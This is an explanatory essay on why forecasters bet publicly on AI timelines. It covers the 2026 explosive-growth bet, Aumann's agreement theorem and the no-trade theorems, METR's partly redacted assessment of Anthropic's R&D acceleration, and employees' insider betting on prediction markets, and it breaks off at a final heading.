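# Why forecasters with shared evidence still make public bets on AI timelines

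## How a bet on AI timelines works and what its odds say

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated milestone. Most people quote only one point of it, usually the year by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of having been reached. Economists, AI researchers and writers who follow the field can all read the same papers, test results and economic statistics, but they disagree about timelines by years and sometimes decades. Some of them bet money on these disagreements in public, under their own names.

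A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give it, so a timeline amounts to a credence for every date. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. A bet on whether that milestone will be reached by the end of 2027 would depend only on this credence, so the same forecasters' expectations for 2035 would be irrelevant.

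### Milestones

People who compare timelines often have different milestones in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six, ranging from an AI system with some particular capability, through the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, to the death of every human. The choice of capability also matters. Lifland and his co-authors make separate forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the best human ones, and a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

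The choice of milestone can move a forecast date by most of a century. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two medians from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. Rewording a question without changing the definition could shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Two people who give different years may therefore be predicting different events and not disagree at all.

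Bettors have to agree on which AI milestone will settle the bet. Some choose a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems for AI systems. Such a score is easy to check and tends to be reached early. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach near-maximum scores on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. Other bettors choose an AI that can do most jobs, which leaves much more room for dispute at the deadline.

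A third choice is a rate of economic growth. Explosive growth means yearly growth far above the historical norm, but the threshold varies. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set it at more than 30 percent a year for world output. Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders used the same figure in a bet reproduced in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. Barnett wins if world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043. The most extreme choice is extinction. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have a bet on whether the world will end by 2030 (Econlib, 2017). Yudkowsky, who bet that it will, received his money at the start.

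Forecasters who agree about one AI milestone can disagree about another. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. For economic reasons, they still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Two people can therefore take opposite sides of a bet on growth even if they expect a superhuman AI researcher at about the same date.

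### Stakes, odds and implied probability

To make a bet, two sides agree on a claim, a deadline and a resolution criterion, which is the written test for deciding who won. The yes side wins if the claim comes true by the deadline, and the no side wins otherwise. Each side's stake is the sum it pays if it loses, and the odds are the ratio of the stakes.

Suppose the yes side stakes *Y* dollars and the no side stakes *N*. A yes bettor with credence *p* wins *N* with probability *p* and loses *Y* with probability 1 − *p*. The expected gain is

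*pN* − (1 − *p*)*Y* = *p*(*Y* + *N*) − *Y*

and it equals zero when *p* = *Y* / (*Y* + *N*). That break-even credence is the implied probability of the bet: the yes side's stake divided by the sum of both stakes. Odds of 1:1 imply 50 percent, and odds of 9:1 against the claim imply 10 percent.

If π is the implied probability, the yes bettor's expected gain is (*p* − π)(*Y* + *N*). A no bettor with credence *q* in the same claim expects to gain (π − *q*)(*Y* + *N*). If both care only about expected money, the yes bettor accepts when *p* is above π, and the no bettor accepts when *q* is below π.

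### The August 2026 growth bet

On August 14, 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet about economic growth on the social network X, and the philosopher William MacAskill replied with terms the same day. By August 16, five people had agreed on the wager set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that US real GDP per capita, which is the country's inflation-adjusted output divided by its population, will rise by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho bet that it will not. The wager consists of three bets, each between two people, all at the same odds.

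| Fast-growth side | Stake | No-fast-growth side | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | Total | $240,000 |

Growth of 15 percent a year is far above normal. According to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), total US output has grown by an average of 3.1 percent a year since 1947, and output per person has grown more slowly because the population also grew. An economy growing 15 percent a year would double in about five years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030, and total growth reaches 15 percent a year only in its "extreme" scenario, in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

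The bettors spent much of their negotiation on what should count as growth. Moll posted a clause to exclude rebounds from recessions. Under it, the fast-growth side wins only if output per person in some quarter is at least 15 percent above the previous peak, meaning the highest quarterly figure recorded up to one year before. Without the clause, that side could win because of a recovery from a slump. If output per person fell from 100 to 87 and then climbed back to 100, it would have grown by almost 15 percent in the recovery year but by zero measured from the peak, and Americans would be no richer than before.

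Under a clause MacAskill posted, the population in "per capita" includes only human beings, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. Otherwise, counting millions of AI workers could lower output per person during the boom he is betting on.

A sharp threshold still has some odd consequences. MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen would lose the bet if growth were 14 percent for three years in a row, which would leave Americans 48 percent richer, but they would win if it were 16 percent for one year and the economy then stagnated.

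The bet uses figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US agency that publishes the national accounts. The fast-growth side wins as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, which could happen years before the deadline. The other side wins if none has appeared when the BEA first publishes its estimate for the last quarter of 2033, expected in early 2034. If a quarter's result is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the parties wait for the BEA's third estimate of that quarter. Later revisions do not reopen a settled bet.

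This precaution matters because the BEA revises its growth estimates. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the annual rate of growth in total output for that quarter to 4.3 percent, from a first estimate of 3.4 percent. A revision of that size in one quarter would move a 15 percent yearly figure by about a quarter of a percentage point, enough to turn a narrow loss into a win. If the agency stops publishing the series or the parties dispute the result, a neutral arbiter they have yet to choose will decide.

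All the stakes are in August 2026 dollars and will be adjusted for inflation at settlement using the US consumer price index. If consumer prices rise by 25 percent by then, MacAskill would owe $12,500 if he lost, and Moll would owe $50,000 if MacAskill won. Both stakes grow in proportion, so the odds stay the same. The adjustment doesn't account for how much a bettor would value extra money in a boom. If MacAskill wins, Moll would send the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or on threats to humanity's survival, whereas the other bettors would receive their winnings in cash.

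The bettors rely on honor and reputation rather than escrow, in which a third party holds the stakes until the result is known. This avoids locking up cash for seven years, but the loser might not pay. A fast-growth bettor who saw a one-in-ten chance that a losing opponent would default would need a credence of about 22 percent in fast growth to break even.

### What 20 percent means

If payment is certain, the break-even chance of explosive growth is $60,000 divided by $300,000, or 20 percent, for each of the three pairs. If the bettors care only about expected money, the odds imply that MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen put the chance somewhere above 20 percent and Moll and Ho put it somewhere below. The 20 percent figure is neither side's estimate, nor a compromise between the two.

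The odds do not measure how far each bettor's credence is above or below 20 percent, so the same contract can reflect a deep disagreement about the future of the economy or hardly any. Suppose that MacAskill's credence were 30 percent and Moll's 2 percent (both figures are invented). MacAskill would expect to gain 10 percent of the combined $50,000, or $5,000, and Moll 18 percent, or $9,000. If their credences were 21 and 19 percent, each would expect to gain only $500 but would still have reason to accept the bet.

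The odds depend partly on bargaining. Bettors who put the probability at 30 and 2 percent could have settled on any implied probability in between, from odds of 7:3 to 49:1. The sizes of the stakes are also weak evidence of what the bettors believe. Ho has five times as much at risk as Moll, which may mean that Ho is more certain, or only that Ho has more money to spare.

Other evidence narrows the range for Moll's credence. In the article with Imas, published about three weeks after the bet, the two call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely over a longer period than the bet covers, and they cite the bet as money staked on that view. They add that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. Still, few people would call a one-in-five chance extremely unlikely, and the bet sets a higher threshold over a shorter period, so Moll's credence is probably well under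 20 percent. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls the wager a genuine disagreement and sides with Moll. At these odds, that commits its author only to a credence below 20 percent.

Together, the invented MacAskill and Moll expect to make $14,000 from a contract that creates no money, since whatever one wins, the other loses. In general, their joint expected gain is (*p* − *q*)(*Y* + *N*), which is positive only when the yes bettor's credence is higher than the no bettor's. Two people who care only about expected money can therefore both want the bet only if their credences differ.

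### Shared evidence

Both sides of the growth bet have the same access to the BEA's past figures, published growth models and benchmark results. These are shared evidence, meaning data open to both bettors, whether or not both have examined it or draw the same conclusions from it.

In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues gave this report as the biggest single reason they now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz discussed the same report but put the chance of reaching that milestone in 2027 a little under 50 percent. The two sides could have bet at even odds, with a clause to cover a slowdown. Mowshowitz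 also complained that many people should have shifted months earlier, based on what the AI companies were already saying publicly about their pace.

Carefully studying the other side's arguments does not reliably close such gaps. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially gave this a 5 percent chance, and the median AI expert gave it 25 percent. Participants read one another's arguments and could earn rewards for predicting the other group's answers. At the end, the experts' median was still 25 percent, and the superforecasters' had fallen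 to 2.5 percent. The institute then had 22 people who disagreed about AI each spend 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarize their opponents' arguments to the opponents' satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

A public bet adds to the shared evidence by showing that each side is willing to take it. Moll sees that MacAskill, who has access to the same statistics, will risk $10,000 on explosive growth, and MacAskill sees that an economist who works on growth will risk four times as much against it. Each might reconsider because of the other's offer. Economists have proved theorems in which rational people who start from the same beliefs would keep reconsidering until neither wanted the bet, which makes it puzzling that forecasters with shared evidence still bet publicly on AI timelines.

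Two forecasters may bet because one knows something the other does not, such as how an unreleased model performs, or has studied public data that the other has not. They may also have started with different priors, the credences they held before considering the evidence, so the same evidence leads them to different conclusions. Risk preferences could also play a role, since someone who needs money more in one future than in another may accept odds that do not match their credence. Or a forecaster may bet to show an audience their conviction, regardless of the expected payout.

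## Why agreement on the evidence should end the betting

Forecasters who have seen different evidence usually give different probabilities that AI will reach a milestone by some date. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two forecasters cannot keep disagreeing once both are fully aware of the difference. Economists later extended his result to bets.

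### The agreement theorem

Aumann assumed that the two forecasters have a common prior, meaning that they would have the same credences if they had the same information. If Moll and MacAskill had a common prior in the August 2026 growth bet, they would give 15 percent growth the same probability once each had read and seen everything the other had. Theorists dispute whether rational people must have a common prior.

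He also assumed Bayesian updating. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a list of possible states of the world, each with a probability. When new evidence arrives, the forecaster removes the states it rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor so that they add to 1.

Finally, the forecasters' credences must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann thought people could achieve this by telling each other their credences, if they trust each other.

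If all of this holds, the two credences must be equal. The forecasters may have based them on completely different evidence, and neither needs to know the other's evidence.

Two people can reach agreement by comparing credences because a credence can reveal the evidence behind it. In one of Aumann's examples, two people consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. When they compare these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

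Aumann called the proof mathematically trivial once the framework is in place. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's credence in a milestone is *a* and Bob's is *b*. Let *S* be the set of states that their common knowledge leaves open. Alice's own evidence may narrow *S* to one of several groups of states, but her credence must be *a* in every group, or it would not be common knowledge. The milestone therefore has probability *a* in *S* as a whole. Bob's evidence divides *S* into different groups, and the same reasoning gives *b*. But a common prior gives the milestone only one probability within *S*, so *a* = *b*.

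### Reaching agreement by talking

People rarely start out with common knowledge of each other's credences, so they have to reach it by talking. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) describe a rule of conversation they first studied in 1982. Two people take turns announcing their credences, and each updates on the other's latest announcement.

Another example adapted from Aumann shows how this works. It has four equally likely states. AI reaches the milestone by the deadline in states 1 and 4 and misses it in states 2 and 3. Alice learns whether the state is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4, and Bob learns only whether it is state 4.

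| State | AI reaches the milestone? | What Alice knows | Alice's credence | What Bob knows | Bob's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | No | 1 or 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | No | 3 or 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 or 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the true state is 1. Alice speaks first and says 1/2. Bob learns nothing from this, because she would have said 1/2 in every state. Bob says 1/3. He would have said 1 in state 4, so his answer rules that state out. Alice's credence stays at 1/2, since she already knew that the state was 1 or 2. If she had known instead that it was 3 or 4, only state 3 would now remain, and her credence would have dropped to 0. So when Alice repeats 1/2, Bob can rule out state 3. That leaves him with states 1 and 2, so he moves to 1/2.

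Alice says the same number twice, but only the repetition changes Bob's mind.

Aumann used the four states to show that knowing each other's credences is not enough for agreement. Before the conversation starts, Alice can work out that Bob's credence is 1/3, and Bob can work out that hers is 1/2. But Bob thinks the state might be 3, in which case Alice would not know whether his credence was 1/3 or 1. Forecasters who have read each other's published timelines but not discussed them could be in the same position.

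Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that with a finite number of states, this kind of conversation always ends in agreement. Until the two agree, every exchange rules out at least one more state, and eventually none are left to rule out.

Forecasters may still agree on a poor estimate. Suppose AI will reach a milestone if and only if two fair coins land the same way up, and each of two forecasters sees a different coin. Both put the probability at 1/2 and have nothing left to discuss, although their combined information would settle the question. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the question of when an agreed estimate will be approximately correct as open.

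### The no-trade theorem

Bettors do not have to announce their credences. The growth bettors have revealed at most which side of 20 percent each is on, but under Aumann's premises even that disagreement would be impossible.

Suppose it is common knowledge that MacAskill's credence in 15 percent growth is above 20 percent and Moll's is below 20 percent. MacAskill's credence is then above 20 percent in every state their common knowledge leaves open, so the probability of 15 percent growth across all those states is also above 20 percent. Moll's credence is below 20 percent in every one of those states, so the same reasoning puts that probability below 20 percent, which is a contradiction if they share a prior.

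Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved a no-trade theorem that also covers people who care about risk. They assumed that the parties are risk-averse or indifferent to risk, and that before any new information arrives, no remaining trade would benefit one party without hurting another. With a common prior, the second assumption means that the parties have no unexploited gains from sharing risk. For example, a farmer who fears a bad harvest and an insurer who could cheaply cover the loss must already have signed a contract.

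When the parties trade, it must be common knowledge that each finds the trade acceptable. Given these premises, private information can never lead to a trade that anyone strictly prefers to no trade. If everyone is strictly risk-averse, they do not trade at all.

If private information did make both parties want to trade, in circumstances that were common knowledge between them, they could have agreed beforehand to make that trade in those circumstances and do nothing otherwise. Both would have expected to gain from that agreement, but the theorem assumes that no such agreements were left to make before the information arrived.

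Milgrom and Stokey's theorem does not require a full common prior. The parties must agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the milestone were coming and if it were not, but they may disagree about the chance of the milestone itself. If they do, they will want to bet at the outset. Once they have made all the bets they want, private evidence gives them no reason to make more.

### What accepting a bet reveals

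Before Alice and Bob talk, her credence is 1/2 and his is 1/3. They consider a bet with an implied probability of 40 percent, in which Alice stakes $40 on the milestone and Bob stakes $60 against it. Alice expects to gain $10 and Bob about $6.67.

But Bob would refuse this bet in state 4, where he knows he would lose. Alice would therefore refuse it if she knew that the state was 3 or 4, because Bob would accept only in state 3, where she would lose. So if Alice says she is willing to bet, Bob can conclude that the state is 1 or 2. His credence rises to 1/2, and he now expects to lose $10 on a bet that had looked good to him.

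Geanakoplos and Sebenius proved in *Don't Bet on It* (1982) that two parties will not agree to any bet if they share a prior and each knows what kinds of evidence the other could have. Just by discussing whether a proposed bet is acceptable, they reveal enough of their private information to make it unacceptable. If Moll and MacAskill had met these premises, one of them would have backed out during their exchange on X.

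The reasoning can take several steps, and people who stop early may still bet. Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with an example that applies equally well to a bet on an AI milestone. Two people consider betting a dollar each at even odds. One of five signals has occurred, and each person has only partial information about which one.

| Signal | Probability that it occurs and AI reaches the milestone | Probability that it occurs and AI misses it | Chance of the milestone given the signal | What the yes bettor knows | What the no bettor knows |
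|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose signal 3 has occurred. The yes bettor knows only that the signal is 3 or 4 and gives the milestone a 2/3 chance. The no bettor knows only that the signal is 2 or 3 and gives the milestone a 1/3 chance. If neither thinks about the other's reasons, both accept the bet.

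A slightly more careful yes bettor asks which signals would make the no bettor willing to bet. The no bettor would find the bet attractive after either signal 3 or signal 4, so the yes bettor seems to learn nothing from the no bettor's acceptance, and both still bet.

A fully rational bettor also considers why the other side is willing to bet. After signal 1, the no bettor would see an 80 percent chance of the milestone and refuse. So a yes bettor who knows that the signal is 1 or 2 and finds a willing opponent can infer that it is 2, where the chance is only 25 percent, and should refuse. Similarly, the yes bettor would refuse after signal 5, so a no bettor who knows that the signal is 4 or 5 and finds a willing opponent can infer that it is 4, where the chance is 75 percent, and should refuse too. That leaves only signal 3, where both would accept. The chance there is exactly 50 percent,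 so neither side expects to gain from the bet, and anyone even slightly risk-averse would turn it down.

Milgrom and Stokey report that a colleague called their result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

### How much talk agreement takes

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that reaching agreement takes only a modest amount of talk. The time needed therefore seems unlikely to explain why real forecasters keep disagreeing, though Aaronson suspected that it did when he began studying the problem.

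If two people with a common prior take turns announcing their credences, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages to get within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each of them knows. For example, they need at most 64 messages to get within 25 percentage points of each other with 75 percent probability, and at most 1,000 to get within 10 points with 90 percent probability.

Aaronson's proof tracks the average of each person's squared credence over all possible states. As long as there is at least a δ chance that the two people's credences differ by more than ε, each message leaves the listener's average more than δε² above the speaker's. The average cannot exceed 1, so they can exchange at most 1/(δε²) messages before that chance falls below δ.

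Stating an exact number can take a long message, so Aaronson also considered two-bit messages meaning "high", "low" or "medium". In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson cite his result as showing that about 1,000 bits are enough for agreement within 10 points, and about a million for agreement within one. These figures leave out a constant factor. The limit Aaronson proved for two-bit messages is about 3,000 times higher, although he did not try to reduce it.

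People can come close to agreement even if they reveal only what they would do, such as accept or refuse a bet, and not what they believe. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) proves that the number of rounds this takes grows only in proportion to 1/(εδ).

Too little discussion is therefore a weak explanation for disagreements about AI. The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did not converge in 20 hours or more, which is enough time for 1,000 announcements at less than one a minute.

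Calculation may be a more serious obstacle. A Bayesian has to keep track of every possible state, and 10,000 yes-or-no facts produce 2 to the power of 10,000 of them. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets people with limited computing power imitate Bayesians so well that nobody reading the conversation could tell the difference. The work required does not grow with the number of facts, but it is exponential in 1/ε⁶, and 1/ε⁶ is already a million when ε is 10 percentage points. Aaronson admits this is impractical. He showed that forecasters need little conversation to agree, but not that they could do the arithmetic.

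### Whether real forecasters meet the premises

Even a long record of disagreement between two people does not prove that they have broken any of Aumann's premises. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that almost any finite series of announced credences could come from two perfect Bayesians with a common prior. The two could repeat different numbers for a hundred rounds and then suddenly agree. The only exception is a conversation in which one person claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree.

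People can predict their disagreements, which is more telling. Hanson (2002) proved in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that if two people share a prior, neither can ever publicly forecast whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own.

In an example from Aaronson, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90 percent. If they meet Aumann's premises, Alice should expect Bob to move to 90 percent, not just to the 10 or 15 percent he might choose out of respect for her. He may end up at 85 or 95, depending on what else he knows, but if her best guess were anything other than 90, she would be expecting him to misuse what she has just told him.

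Debates about AI timelines don't look like this. Anyone who has followed Moll and MacAskill could guess which of them will give the lower chance of explosive growth the next time someone asks. So at least one of the premises must fail for them, or for forecasters like them.

Cowen and Hanson point out that near-certainty limits disagreement almost as much as common knowledge does. If two people are highly confident that they have understood each other and that both are sincere, their credences can differ only slightly. The essay *Contra Common Knowledge* argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world, since no one can be sure that a message got through, that the other person knows it did, and so on forever. Even if that is right, a small doubt about whether MacAskill meant what he posted could not explain a large gap between his credence and Moll's.

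The theorem's conclusion can also hold when people update imperfectly. Geanakoplos identified kinds of information-processing errors that people can make and still be unable to agree to disagree. Cowen and Hanson add that the theorem can apply to someone with many biases if some rational part of the person treats the biased impressions as data and tries to correct for them. But Aumann noted that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias, and so discount what they hear.

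According to Cowen and Hanson, the common prior is the one assumption that makes a big difference. Bayesians with different priors can disagree openly and indefinitely. Cowen and Hanson leave open whether such disagreements are rational and ask whether they are honest. They call a disagreement honest if both sides meet the standards of rationality that they apply to other people, so someone can be dishonest in this sense without lying.

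"Are Disagreements Honest?" suggests that disagreement on so many subjects could come from a belief most people hold without needing evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey the paper cites, 94 percent of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Yet people readily object to this belief in others, for example in a manager who trusts his own judgment on an engineering question over that of better qualified subordinates. If most disagreements come from a bias that the disputants would condemn in anyone else, then most disagreements are dishonest by the paper's definition.

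Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare honest disputants must be. If one person in 10,000 among two billion met their standard, and each person had 100 long conversations with random partners, about 1,000 pairs would have found each other and stopped disagreeing on matters where self-flattery plays a part. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from some that resemble cult leaders and followers. This is thin evidence, since two people who quietly agree about everything would attract little attention. Their whole argument rests on what they call "stylized facts" about how people argue, and they describe their conclusion as tentative.

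This argument does not apply neatly to AI timelines, where forecasters often have good reason to trust their own judgment. Superforecasters have predicted accurately in the past, and AI researchers know how the systems work. Cowen and Hanson would reply that both sides should take these advantages into account. If Mary has better eyesight than John, he too should give more weight to what she saw. AI experts and superforecasters failed to converge in the 2022 tournament. Each group may have overrated its own way of thinking, or the arguments they exchanged may have been weak.

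### Which premise each explanation denies

Explaining the bets by different starting beliefs means rejecting the assumption of a common prior. Two Bayesians with different priors can each know exactly what the other thinks and still both expect to profit from a bet. But they have reason to be wary of a willing opponent. Morris, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, found that if such people also have private information, there can be a range of odds at which they will not bet on either side.

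Betting because of risk preferences is compatible with Aumann's theorem, but it conflicts with Milgrom and Stokey's premise that the parties have nothing left to gain from sharing risk. Two forecasters could give explosive growth the same chance and still bet on it, if one would need the money more in a boom and the other more in a slump.

The signalling explanation holds that bettors care about more than the payout, whereas the traders in Milgrom and Stokey's model value only the goods they end up with. A forecaster who gains readers or credibility from a public bet might accept odds that are slightly unfavorable financially, and so might the opponent. Two people with the same credence could then both benefit from betting against each other.

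Private information is consistent with the premises of Aumann's theorem and of Milgrom and Stokey's, which allow people to have any amount of it. Suppose an employee of an AI company has seen an unreleased model perform unusually well and offers an outsider a bet that a milestone will arrive early. The outsider cannot see the test results but can see the offer, and knows why someone in that job might make it. If the premises hold, the outsider's credence in an early milestone rises until the bet is no longer attractive, so the employee cannot profit from the information by betting on it.

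Milgrom and Stokey found this disturbing because it would leave traders with no reason to gather information. Private information leads to a bet only if something else also goes wrong. The outsider might not ask why the employee is so willing to bet, or might stop reasoning one step too soon, like the bettors in Milgrom and Stokey's example who accept a dollar bet on signal 3.

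## Private information and public evidence nobody has examined

Private information is evidence that one bettor has and the other cannot get. An engineer who has watched an unreleased model work through a benchmark has private information about when AI will reach a given score on it, and someone betting against her can only guess what she saw. The benchmark's questions are shared evidence if anyone can download them, even if only one bettor has done so, because the other could read them the same day.

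Private information gives its owner an obvious reason to bet, but by the logic of the no-trade theorem, it should also discourage others from accepting the bet. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company will release its next model this month, and a stranger offers to bet $100 at even odds that it will. Based on that estimate, the outsider would gain $40 on average by accepting.

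But the stranger may work at the company. Suppose an employee knows the release date and makes the offer only if it falls within the month, while an enthusiast with no special knowledge makes the offer regardless. If the outsider considers the two equally likely, the offer should raise their estimate of the chance of a release from 30 to 46 percent, and the expected gain drops to about $8. If the chance that the stranger is an employee is above 57 percent, the outsider should refuse.

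Employees can make money in this example only because enthusiasts offer the same bets. If every such offer came from someone who knew the date, outsiders would turn them all down. The no-trade theorem doesn't cover the enthusiasts, who bet for fun or for some other reason unrelated to what they know, and outsiders can't tell an employee's offer from theirs.

The bet can also go ahead if the outsider sees an expected gain of $40 and never asks why the stranger is offering it.

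### What AI companies keep to themselves

Companies that build the strongest models have measurements nobody else can see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators data on how it trains its models, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, and let them interview staff. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a wide range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

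The public can read that estimate but not most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Bettors would badly want that analysis because it would help them judge whether the acceleration will last.

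Outsiders can still learn from the conclusion alone. In Aumann's coin example, each person could work out the other's toss from the credence the other announced. Similarly, a reader who trusts METR can move toward its estimate without seeing the data. But the reader cannot check whether they would have interpreted the data the same way. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. So giving everyone access might not have produced agreement.

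An earlier document shows how far public and private versions of the same evidence can differ. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, and METR read a private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the speed-up of Anthropic's research as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

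"Less than two" and "about two" both accurately describe 1.97, but someone who read "less than two" might have imagined 1.3. Anyone who had seen the private version in August would have had an advantage in betting on what METR would publish in November.

The advantage would have been smaller against someone who had read Anthropic's other publications. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic's documentation for its Opus 5.5 model already contained an estimate of at least 1.5. Documentation for a Haiku model put the figure at about 1.7, and adding the scores of unreleased models raised it to about 1.9. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. These figures may not all measure quite the same thing, but only the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 required private data, and it is smaller than the gap between Greenblatt's forecast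 and 1.7.

The internal scores of unreleased models don't fit the view that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz concedes that someone could hold this view based on public models alone.

Private information of this kind usually puts its owner months ahead, not years. OpenAI had GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff knew the model's abilities about seven months before the public did. That lead helps far more in a bet that ends next quarter than in one that runs to the end of 2033, like the August 2026 growth bet. A leaked benchmark score would probably not change Moll's mind about that bet, since his doubts about explosive growth are economic.

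### Betting on company secrets

Employees who want to profit from what they know can use prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, websites where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. An insider there only needs somebody willing to trade at the current price and does not have to persuade a particular opponent to accept a suspicious offer.

Companies are scrambling to keep staff from betting on confidential information, Rocket Drew reports in The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*, at a time when wagers on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. OpenAI fired an employee, and its applications chief, Fidji Simo, told staff that the person had used confidential company information in prediction markets. The company has not disclosed the person's name or the details of the trades, according to the Wired report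 quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, so it is unclear whether the bets were on a model release. Apple restricted its employees' participation in prediction markets in November 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026).

The largest sum comes from a case that has little to do with AI. US prosecutors allege that Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon". According to Fortune (2026), they accuse him of betting on the year's most searched-for people after seeing Google's list before the company published it.

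The prediction markets have been less hostile to insiders. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes how the platforms courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets are a useful signal. When an informed employee buys a contract, its price tends to move toward the right answer, and anyone can learn from the new price. The traders on the other side lose money to the employee.

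No comparable list exists for most AI timelines, because nobody inside a company has a document giving the year in which AI will transform the economy. Inside information would still help with some bets. Drew found that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 percent chance of announcing in the following year that it had developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system as smart as a person. OpenAI's executives have some control over what they announce, so knowing their plans would help with that bet. It would help much less with another question Drew mentions, whether AGI will arrive before or after 2036, which traders on the play-money site Manifold considered about equally likely.

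Secret knowledge is also unlikely to explain bets that people make under their own names. An employee who publicly bet on confidential plans would give their employer evidence for firing them.

### Seven milestones and two takers

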